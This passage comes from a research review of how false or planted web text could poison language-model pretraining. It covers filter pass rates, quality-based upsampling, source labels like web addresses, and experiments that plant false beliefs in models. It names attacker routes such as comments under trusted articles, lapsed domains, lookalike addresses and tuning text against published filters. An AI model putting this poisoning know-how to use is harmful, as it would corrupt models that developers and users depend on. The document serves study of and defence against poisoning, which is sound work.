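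The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the whole crawl, and most pages have no comment section. For a page with one, the first term drops out and the chance rises to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. That figure may be too high. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate how many pages are open, because a saved copy of a page does not show whether the site blocks automated comments.

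They also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Like the 6.5% estimate for false Wikipedia edits, this comparison assumes that an attacker reaches every available page.

The quality of the comment made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with the inserted ones, a gap that the researchers do not consider significant. The filters assess a whole document, so a few dozen words at the bottom of a long article probably change its score very little. The planted claim is accepted because of the article above it, so the attacker does not need to forge anything.

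Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed most of the effect of unnatural poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce gibberish, but it left about two thirds of the claims favouring one company over another. Rewriting is meant to preserve a passage's meaning, which includes any plausible false claims.

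By contrast, Graf and colleagues concluded that advertisements do not reach the training text at all, however respectable the host site. An advertiser can pay to have text appear on thousands of reputable sites, but advertising networks insert that text with scripts that run after a page has loaded. Common Crawl saves the page before any scripts run, so the archive contains empty placeholders where the advertisements would be.

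### Text that a classifier does catch

Quality classifiers do stop some poison. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to help dataset owners prove that somebody trained a model on their data. It uses optimisation to find sequences of words that teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, without either appearing in the training data. The method worked in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters when these sequences made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

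The resulting text is gibberish made of unrelated words and fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran it through a quality classifier from NVIDIA, which labelled every sample low quality. They had not tried to disguise it, and they say later work could make such text harder to detect.

They also found that a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, would catch their samples. But Zhang and colleagues report that Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for genuine text from FineWeb, so a filter that favoured predictable writing would rank the false text higher.

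Together, the two results suggest that classifiers are a reasonable defence against attacks that need strange-looking text, such as some backdoors, but offer little protection against belief manipulation, which needs only ordinary sentences.

### How a score becomes repetition

A page that passes the filters enters the training set once. Some developers also use quality scores to decide how many times the model trains on it.

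In earlier models, repetition usually depended on the source. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, a collection of Reddit-recommended pages 2.9 times, and two collections of books 1.9 and 0.43 times. It went through the filtered Common Crawl text only 0.44 times, so more than half of that text went unused. An outsider's text written in Wikipedia's style would still have been repeated only at Common Crawl's rate.

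Olmo 3 attaches repetition to the score instead. For each topic, Ettinger and colleagues drew a curve, *f*(*q*), that gives the number of copies for text at quality percentile *q*. The number of copies for a quality tier between percentiles *a* and *b* is the average height of the curve over that range:

copies = (1 / (*b* − *a*)) × ∫ *f*(*q*) d*q*, from *a* to *b*

The area under the whole curve determines how much text the topic supplies. An area of 2 means the topic contributes twice as many tokens as its pool contains. The team chose the limit of seven copies by experiment.

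Suppose that a topic with their example curve has a pool of 100 billion tokens, and that the developers want 100 billion tokens from it for training. (Those two totals are invented for the illustration.)

| Quality of text | Tokens in the pool | Copies | Tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 40 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Middle 55% | 55 billion | 1.18 on average | 65 billion |
| Top 5% | 5 billion | 7 | 35 billion |

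The top 5% of the pool supplies more than a third of the model's training text. A page would go from about 1.2 appearances to seven if it moved from the middle group to the top tier, and from none to seven if it moved there from the bottom. Its influence would probably grow less than its number of appearances, because each further repetition has less effect on the model.

This repetition also gets around one of the better defences against mass posting. Olmo 3's pipeline removes exact and near copies before scoring pages, so an attacker gains almost nothing by publishing the same page a thousand times. But the curve then repeats pages that scored well, and an attacker's well-written page qualifies as easily as anyone else's. A high score can also help a page later, since 22.5% of the tokens in Olmo 3's second, shorter training stage came from a high-quality selection of Common Crawl pages.

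The apparent subject of a page matters too. Experiments with small models led Ettinger and colleagues to give science, mathematics and software much more weight than they have on the web. Reflection made a similar choice for Beam. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam trained on its science and technology text 2.11 times on average, compared with 1.51 times for general English web pages and 0.71 times for pages in other languages. False text that passed as technical writing might therefore be repeated more often because of its genre as well as its score.

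Other projects consider how often a document occurs on the web, but their findings conflict. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) finds that heavily duplicated documents in DCLM's collection tend to be better than average. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, finds that they are generally worse. It criticises an earlier scheme that included ten copies of any document with more than 1,000 duplicates, and bases its own weights on how often its filters reject documents with a given number of duplicates. A scheme that simply rewarded duplication would again favour attackers who post the same text many times.

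How developers combine such signals also affects how hard the signals are to exploit. One method in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* ranks each document by the worse of two results, its classifier score and its number of duplicates, so a page must do well on both to rank highly. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes repeating documents separately for each signal and then merging the results, so a high value on one signal could be enough to get a document some extra copies.

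None of these experiments tests text written deliberately to be repeated in training. Zhang and colleagues measured whether documents survived filtering, but did not assign them to tiers or train a model on them. They found that 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above DCLM's threshold. This makes it plausible that such text would reach Olmo 3's high tiers, because Olmo 3's classifier was trained on much the same examples as DCLM's. However, the classifiers differ, and Olmo 3 ranks pages only against others on the same topic. Graf and colleagues say that no one has yet analysed how much attackers could gain by refining their text against published filters. The Allen Institute for AI has released Olmo 3's quality classifier, so researchers could at least find out which tiers the refined text would reach without training a model.

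## Training experiments in which documents carry source labels

Upsampling can show a model one page seven times and another only once. A model might also learn more from each exposure to a text that carries signs of a reliable source. Ordinary training data cannot show whether it does, because reputable sources also differ from the rest of the web in subject, style and how often other pages repeat them. Some researchers have therefore built artificial training sets in which sources differ only in their labels. Others have put real web addresses in front of real pages and measured how the model's test scores change.

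### A tag with a good record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can make a model prefer one source over another. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They had six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias, such as *xyz* for Cleopatra, so the model could use what it already knew about her only if it connected *xyz* with her.

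Short texts called definitions provided that connection. Each began with a tag, a random six-character string that stood for a source, and then gave the alias and the real name. In the example below, *qwerty* is the reliable tag and *plomfi* is the unreliable one.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: definition | *qwerty xyz Cleopatra* | *plomfi abc Socrates* |
| Stage 1: answers in separate documents | *xyz* was a queen (fits) | *abc* lived in the UK (does not fit) |
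| Stage 2: definition of a new alias | *qwerty bgn Darwin* | *plomfi qwe Curie* |
| Test after stage 2 | Do the model's answers about *bgn* fit Darwin? | Do its answers about *qwe* fit Curie? |

In stage 1, a definition with the reliable tag always helps to predict the answers about its alias and one with the unreliable tag never does, although nothing in the text identifies either tag as reliable. Stage 2 contains only definitions, for people and aliases that are new to the experiment. Because there are no questions to answer, treating the two tags differently doesn't improve the model's predictions in this stage.

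Across 20 runs, the model still answered more questions correctly about new aliases that carried the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant, and it widened when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from stage 1. The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well, but its answers drew more on the definitions with the reliable tag. This effect is called implicit meta-learning, and nobody designed the training to produce it.

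Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was true. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, the tags made no difference. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. A trusted reference site taken over by an attacker would probably be in a similar position, since most of its pages would still be accurate.

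One result doesn't fit this pattern. The researchers also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen in stage 1. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the trusted one. They could not explain this, and the trusted tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. Stage 1 may have taught the model to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. If so, an unknown site would lose little by lacking a famous label.

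The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because larger models have learned more of the facts that the test requires. The team also found it in three other model families. But in most of the tests it appeared only when the real name came last in the definition, whereas facts on the web appear in every order. This matches a known weakness of language models, which often learn that "A is B" but cannot answer that B is A.

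Berglund, Stickland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Taken out of context* (2023). *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites both their work and Krasheninnikov's as showing that models internalise more from reliable sources when other training text confirms what those sources say. Berglund and colleagues warn that their datasets were small and artificial, and that real pretraining data could make such indirect learning either harder or easier.

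In these experiments, a source is "reliable" if it agrees with the rest of the training data, whether or not the data are true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that popular conspiracy theories could poison a model, deliberately or by accident, because they appear to have consistent support. A group of false pages that support one another might gain some influence over a model this way without imitating a trusted source.

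### Why a trusted tag might work

During training, each text produces a gradient, a list of small parameter changes that would make the model predict that text better. Let **d** be the gradient for a definition and **q** the gradient for a matching question and answer. If the model takes one small training step of size *η* on the definition, its error on the answer changes by roughly

−*η* (**d** · **q**)

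When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, so learning the definition also reduces the error in the answer. When they are unrelated, the product is near zero, and the model may memorise the definition without being able to use it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how closely the two gradients aligned by their cosine similarity:

(**d** · **q**) / (|**d**| |**q**|)

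They measured the alignment on definitions and questions from stage 2 while the model was still in stage 1, before it had trained on any of them. The alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. Stage 1 had apparently changed the model so that training on a definition with this tag would improve its later answers more.

The cause of this alignment is less clear. One suggestion is that it is a side effect of training on small batches of text, which is known to favour parameters whose gradients agree across batches. The effect did weaken as the batches grew and almost vanished when each batch contained the whole dataset. However, the model's accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the test is inconclusive.

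The researchers also tested whether the model retrieves a fact's source when it answers. They trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The classifier failed for the standard word order. This suggests that the source has its effect during learning and that the model does not retrieve it afterwards. If the same is true of large models, telling a model later that a source had been compromised might not undo what it had learned from that source.

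Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their data as toy datasets and leave tests on real training data to others. Their work makes it plausible that models give some sources more weight, but it does not show how much more a real publisher would get.

### A marker that protects useful facts from junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect in an experiment on how much a model can remember. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They picked most of these facts at random from fixed lists, so they could calculate how much information a model had stored. For example, a birth city chosen from 200 possibilities is worth log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A model could store about two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times,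 and about one bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times.

They then mixed the useful biographies with junk. Seven eighths of the training text described people drawn from a pool of 100 million. Each of these people appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. The researchers made training eight times longer so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. In some runs, they also put a special token at the start of every useful biography. The table compares the useful knowledge the model stored with the amount it stored after 100 exposures without junk.

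| Other training text | Marker on useful text | Exposures per useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 100% |
| Seven eighths junk | No | 100 | As little as 5% |
| Seven eighths junk | No | 300 | About 33% |
| Seven eighths junk | No | 1,000 | About 77% |
| Seven eighths junk | Yes | 100 | About 50% |
| Seven eighths junk | Yes | 300 | About 100% |
| Seven eighths highly repetitive text | No | 100 | 100% |

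At 100 exposures, the marker increased the stored knowledge up to tenfold. At 300, it increased it threefold, so the marker helped more with facts that appeared less often in training, as most poisoned claims would. The model received no explanation of the marker and had to learn during training that marked text was worth storing.

The junk facts in this experiment were as well formed as the useful ones, and none were false, but each appeared too seldom to learn. When the researchers replaced them with endless variations on the biographies of 1,000 people, the junk did no harm. The marker therefore showed which facts would come up again, while Krasheninnikov's tags showed which sources were accurate, so this result does not establish that models learn more from credible sources. A false claim with the marker would presumably benefit too, since the model could not learn from this training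 that the claim was false, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test one.

They compare the marker to a domain name and suggest that developers could put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. If every page carried its domain, they argue, a model would learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge. Their experiment did not test this prediction, because it used two artificial sources and no web addresses.

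### Real addresses in front of real pages

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts a line with the page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model learns to predict the document but not the label. The last 10% of training uses plain documents, because people will normally use the finished model without labels. Without this final stage, a model tested without labels averaged only 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model with ordinary training.

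With both stages, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The team also found gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with text from three collections. Each result rests on a single training run because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

To test whether the model needed to understand the addresses, the researchers replaced each one with a random string that was the same for every page from that domain. The average was again 56.7, so it was evidently enough for pages from one source to share a label, even a meaningless one. The researchers offer two explanations. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed, or the labels may just help it organise mixed text, without any judgement about quality. The random-string result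 is compatible with both explanations, but only the first would give a trusted address extra influence.

In a later study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label by training models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. The model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. But the gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without the examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9 and the ordinary model 46.7. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because their data, model and test software differed from MeCo's.

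Their most relevant result for credibility is that labeling each page with a whole-number quality score did not clearly make training more effective. Adding the score to the address cancelled the address's benefit, and the average fell from 47.8 to 46.1.

A partly different team from the same group revised this conclusion in *Beyond URLs*. The original quality labels had only three values because FineWeb-Edu had already discarded low-scoring pages. With the unrounded score, which has at least ten times as many levels, training on 60 billion tokens was as effective as training on 100 billion without it, the same gain as with the address. More detailed descriptions of topic and format also helped. The averages below come from nine tests with five worked examples each.

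| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address after the domain | 46.9 |
| Opening "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, detailed | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, open-ended description | 47.3 |

These differences are small, although the researchers repeated the better-performing runs three times. The results suggest that a label helps when it divides the collection finely, by source, quality or subject. Combining detailed quality scores with addresses did no better in the end than using no label. If the models were adding up evidence of credibility, two good signals should have helped at least as much as one.

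The domain alone gave about half the benefit of the full web address. Much of the rest seems to depend on the words after the domain, which often summarise the page. This matters for forging because a website's owner can choose those words freely.

*MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text with location labels, concludes that the web address field probably supplied most of the useful signal, partly because an address can reveal the country, region and news outlet a page came from. This information is lost when the page is converted to plain text.

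### When labels make a model worse

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly, because test scores on real text cannot show why labels help only some of the time. Each sequence followed a grammar with five levels, and at each level the researchers chose one of two sets of rules, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal none, some or all of the five choices. Half of the sequences in the labelled training sets had their labels hidden, so the models also had practice without them.

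The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and counted how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

| Choices revealed by the labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

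Models trained with detailed labels did much worse on short prompts. Higuchi and colleagues traced this to the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers to identify the grammar in use from that activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did little better than chance on models trained with detailed labels, but much better on the model trained without labels. Models that had been given the grammar in a label during training had not learned to infer it from a few words. Longer prompts contained enough evidence to make up for this. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that address labels helped only on tests with worked examples, which make the prompt longer.

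So a model can learn to rely on a source label instead of evidence in the text. This might protect it against pages that merely sound authoritative, but it would also give more influence to anyone who could obtain a genuine label.

### What address labels would mean for a forger

*Steerable by Design* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. Suppose that a model's training data came from only Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, it must estimate the source from the text so far, *c*, when it predicts the next token, *x*:

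P(*x* | *c*) = P(*x* | *c*, Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia | *c*) + P(*x* | *c*, Reddit) × P(Reddit | *c*)

The estimates P(Wikipedia | *c*) and P(Reddit | *c*) depend entirely on the text, so the writer can shift them. In an invented example, a word has a probability of 0.8 in Wikipedia and 0.2 on Reddit. If imitating encyclopedia prose raises the estimate for Wikipedia from 10% to 90%, the probability of the word rises from 0.26 to 0.74. But if a label identifies the page as Reddit, the formula no longer uses the estimates, and the probability stays at 0.2. The formula describes how a model continues a text, not how much it learns from one, but it explains why a label could make imitation less useful.

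Models trained without labels seem to form some estimate of quality from the text alone. *Beyond URLs* put the same five blank tokens in front of most of the training text in one experiment. The tokens carried no information, yet they produced part of the benefit of real labels, with an average of 47.1. The model's attention to them also differed between high-quality documents and the rest. Experiments on the wording of false documents test more directly whether such sensitivity makes a false claim more believable.

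An address label comes from the crawler's record of where it fetched the page, so an attacker cannot get a trusted site's label by copying its prose, layout or citations. A fake encyclopedia article on the attacker's own domain would be labeled with that domain. But a false edit to Wikipedia, a page on a hospital's lapsed domain or a comment under a newspaper article would carry the genuine site's label. Address labels would therefore make imitating trusted sites less effective and placing text on their domains more effective. A developer who adopted the labels to speed up training would cause both effects, perhaps unintentionally.

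How hard labels are to forge also depends on how the developer adds them. MeCo writes the web address as ordinary text, in a format that a document could also contain. Fan and colleagues enclose it between two reserved tokens, which separates it more clearly from the page. *Steerable by Design* feeds its labels through a separate encoder, so a document can't insert labels through its text, although these labels describe features of the content rather than web addresses.

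The obvious way to forge an address label is to use a lookalike, which differs from a famous address by a letter or an ending. None of the studies of address labels described here reports training a model on lookalikes, and the indirect evidence is mixed. If developers replace each address with a random string, as in one version of MeCo, a lookalike's label no longer resembles the famous one. But a model trained on readable addresses can respond to the words in them. The MeCo team wrote suitable addresses for each test, many of them invented, and put them before the questions. The model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the same addresses barely affected an ordinary model. A lookalike might therefore benefit from its resemblance to a famous address, although this test measured how a finished model answers, not what it learns from a page.

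These studies also leave out the most direct experiment, which would be to train two models on the same false claim, one with the claim under a respected domain and the other with it under an obscure one, and then ask both about it without any source label. MeCo and its successors measured general test scores, which rose by about one point at best. Those scores don't show how much a respected domain would increase a single false claim's influence on a model.

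At least one developer of large models uses source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun. Each pretraining example began with a readable line giving its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict these labels as well as the text. After that, it learned to predict only the text. The paper does not specify whether "source" means a web address, and "domain" could mean a subject area. Other developers may use similar labels without disclosing them.

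## Training experiments with false documents made more or less credible

Source labels exist only if a developer adds them, so most forgers could not rely on them. Forgers can still change the text itself by naming a respected institution, quoting an expert or writing like a scientist. In experiments with false documents, famous names have so far made no difference, but a formal style has sometimes helped.

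### Famous names, invented names and no names

The most direct test uses synthetic document fine-tuning, a shortcut that trains a finished model further on generated documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started with a description of a world in which it was true. A language model then drafted and revised academic papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents set in that world. The standard training set combined 40,000 of these documents, totaling about 20 million tokens, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

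The planted facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers counted a fact as a belief only if it affected more than the model's direct answers. For example, after training a model on a false baking temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and checked which temperature it used. Most of the facts passed such tests. Most also persisted when the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, though the least plausible facts were more fragile.

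To test credibility, Slocum and colleagues had a language model make small edits to the finished documents. One version replaced all the fictional people and institutions with famous, credible ones, another used believable invented ones, and another removed them. Training on these three versions produced equal belief in the false facts. A further version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered belief on some tests, most clearly on one that itself contains highly technical text. The everyday versions also tended to be more generic, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

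Other features mattered much more. In a separate test, the researchers began with poor documents that contradicted the false story, mentioned it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents consistent with the story, or making them assert it more directly, increased the model's belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Using more kinds of documents while keeping the total at 40,000 barely changed the model's direct answers, but it made the model apply the false fact much more often in indirectly related tasks.

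These results count against the idea that a forger gains much by adding famous names. However, the version without names still consisted of papers, articles and textbook passages in technical prose, rather than plain web pages, so the experiment thoroughly tested the effect of names but only slightly tested the effect of style.

### Documents that call their own claims false

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) found that models came to believe false claims almost as much when the training documents flagged their central claim as false. Training on the flagged documents raised belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% for documents without the flags. If small signs of credibility matter, an outright warning should have had a larger effect.

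A small informal follow-up suggests that some warnings work better than others. The model believed the claim significantly less when it was attributed to a known fiction author or denied by a credible expert. But the experimenter later accepted that differences in phrasing explained much of the pattern, and that the model may have just learned to disbelieve that particular claim. The effect would need to appear across many claims to show that models respond to the source.

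### False text with no trusted source behind it

Other experiments planted false claims without giving them a respectable source. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real Facebook posts claiming that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had said that 183 people faced legal action over fires, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting them.

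The researchers continued training a model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of the 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 repeated the figure of 183.

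A second test varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the inflated number but accurate wording about charges never led to it. This fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that direct assertion matters, and here direct assertion worked in the style of a social media post.

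In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportion of false text instead. They continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and paired each true answer with a plausible false one. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The models' earlier knowledge probably kept false answers in the minority when half the statements were false.

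The statements came in five styles: encyclopedia, news, academic, forum and social media. Comparing these styles would have come close to testing the effect of credibility, but Churina and colleagues mixed them within each training set, so their main results cannot show whether a false encyclopedia entry did more damage than a false forum post.

A model with no earlier knowledge may not favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, models of up to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 43.5–48.8% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. Differences in length between the correct and wrong solutions explained most of the shortfall.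 When the errors were random, the correct share reached 59.0% in the largest of these models. The correct solutions were also favoured over those following another consistent rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem. A consistent falsehood can therefore, but doesn't always, become about as probable to a model as the truth when both appear equally often, even without signs of credibility.

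### Formal style wins some conflicts

The strongest evidence that credible-looking text has an advantage comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. For each person, five texts presented one set in one style, and five presented the other set in another style. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the texts, the researchers checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

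The table shows how often the style named first won. If style made no difference, that style would win about half the time. Since birth dates had an unusually large effect, the last column gives the average for the other four facts.

| Comparison | All five facts | Without birth dates |
|---|---|---|
| News over novel | 63.9% | 59.9% |
| News over social media | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 58.4% |
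| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| News over scientific report | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| Correct spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 55.7% |

The advantage was modest, particularly for facts other than birth dates. News style still beat novels 64.8% of the time when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the advantage did not come from a match between the training text and the test sentences. Three other models of about the same size also preferred news to social media, by margins of 57.2% to 77.3%. Within one model family, larger models had a stronger preference.

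Li and colleagues then tested the effect of source names. They began each biography by attributing it to an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, they added neutral biographies that supported one group's version more often than the other's. They tested the model on the remaining people, for whom the training data contained only one biography from each group.

When the supporting texts were evenly split, the model had almost no preference between the groups. As the split shifted towards one group, the model increasingly favoured that group's claims about the other people too. It could even learn to prefer some issues of a single invented publication based on whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

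The same treatment removed the preference for news style when the supporting evidence was balanced. When nine texts supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's, the model came to prefer novels. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining which features go with claims that other texts confirm. They did not test this in pretraining, because of the cost.

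### Why the results differ

These findings seem to clash. The table sets them beside the experiments with random source tags by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which showed implicit meta-learning.

| Experiment | Sign of credibility | Did it have a record of agreeing with other text? | Did the training text contain a rival claim? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov's tags | Random tag before the text | Yes | Not for the new aliases | Small |
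| Li and colleagues, style | News or scientific prose | Probably, from pretraining | Yes | Modest |
| Li and colleagues, names with even support | Invented newspaper before the text | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Li and colleagues, names with uneven support | Invented newspaper before the text | Yes | Yes | Grew with the record |
| Slocum and colleagues, names | People and institutions in the text | Invented names no, famous names uncertain | No | None |
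| Slocum and colleagues, style | Technical prose | Probably, from pretraining | No | Some, on some tests |

One explanation is that training on so many documents hides the effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents as well, and found that belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. For the more plausible facts, it was already high at 10,000. At 40,000, making the documents somewhat more persuasive might therefore change nothing. Churina and colleagues found that answers tended to flip abruptly after long periods of stability, so a small advantage could matter much more near the point where they flip than far above it.

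Direct questions make this problem worse, as Tian and Rizoiu found with false statements about capital cities. After training on these statements, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. A fixed procedure then picked a capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. The training raised the rate at which this procedure picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Two credible-looking sources could easily tie on the direct question but differ in their effect on decisions.

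Even so, the amount of false text cannot fully explain why famous names had no large effect. Everyday language reduced belief on some of Slocum and colleagues' tests, so those tests could detect a difference. They would probably have detected a large effect of famous names too.

The choice of fine-tuning over pretraining explains less, because Li's and Krasheninnikov's teams both used fine-tuning and found that some sources had an advantage. Pretraining could still produce a different result, since a new model starts with no stylistic preferences and would have to acquire them while learning the false claims.

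The absence of rival claims may matter more. All 40,000 documents in a standard training set from Slocum and colleagues supported the same story, whereas real web text often contains the true version too. However, Krasheninnikov's tags had some effect without any direct conflict, which suggests that rival claims make a preference easier to detect but are not essential.

True text may also limit the damage if it is in the training data from the start. In one experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, false statements about capitals replaced the true ones. Later training on the truth restored the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but accuracy in the card game was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing. A clean model with the same later training scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the poisoned model scored 82.7% after correction. The experiments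 are small, with three runs of one model in the first case.

The best-supported explanation is that a sign of credibility helps only if sources bearing it have a record of agreeing with other training data. Invented newspapers gained an advantage when other texts agreed with them, but had almost none when competing claims had equal support. Models in *Taken out of context* also came to follow the more reliable of two news sources, after training on examples of a chatbot's behaviour that matched that source's description more often than the other's. The invented experts and institutions in Slocum's documents had no such record.

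The result for famous institutions is harder to explain, since their names presumably appear in much accurate text. But a famous name in a document is weak evidence of who wrote it, because news reports, satire and conspiracy theories all mention well-known universities. Formal prose may be a more useful sign because it appears throughout a document and is rarer in careless writing.

Where a source's name appears may also matter. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name from the start of each biography to the end, the model's internal activity no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. A model predicts text from left to right, so a source named after a claim can't help it predict that claim. The names in Slocum's documents could appear anywhere.

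The evidence suggests that a forger would gain little influence from a famous name, some from formal prose, and possibly more from a set of pages that consistently support one another. A forger can easily write formal prose without impersonating anyone, so checking who published a page would not remove this advantage.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies combines pretraining from scratch, low doses, rival claims and a comparison of forged sources with plain ones. The study by Graf and colleagues is a good starting point for one that does. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on filtered web text and made poison 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The largest model would have trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest rate amounts to roughly 520,000 tokens, compared with the 20 million or so that Slocum's team used for each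 fact. Graf's team also compared chat transcripts, questions with answers, and text without speaker labels, but these formats differ in layout, not in apparent source.

To settle the question, researchers would train a model on ordinary web text with several hundred invented facts added, each in two conflicting versions. They would randomly assign one version to plain pages and the other to imitations of a trusted source. The two kinds of page would match in length, clarity and number, because otherwise the model might favor the imitations only for stating their claims more directly. Researchers would test formal prose, named institutions and citations on separate groups of facts. In the ordinary web text, each of these signals would already accompany true claims as often as it really does on the web, so researchers wouldn't need to create that relationship themselves.

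A parallel experiment could fill the gap in the studies of address labels by comparing an obscure address, a lookalike address and a genuine one. It would also show how much more an attacker gains by taking over a genuine address than by forging one.

The number of facts determines how small an advantage the experiment could detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that forged pages win 55% of conflicts instead of 50%, researchers would need about

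(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784 facts

for each signal, if the facts are independent. With ten pages of 100 tokens for each version, those facts would take up 1.6 million tokens, or 0.003% of the largest model's training text. Thus a single training run could test several signals at once, although researchers would want to repeat it to check that the result was stable.

The choice of measure also matters. Krestnikov warns that comparing a correct answer with just one wrong answer can exaggerate a preference. Suppose the correct answer appears half the time and five wrong answers appear a tenth of the time each. A model that merely copies these frequencies will favour the correct answer in every pair, even though it gives all the wrong answers together an equal share. The remedy is to count every alternative:

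share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong answer))

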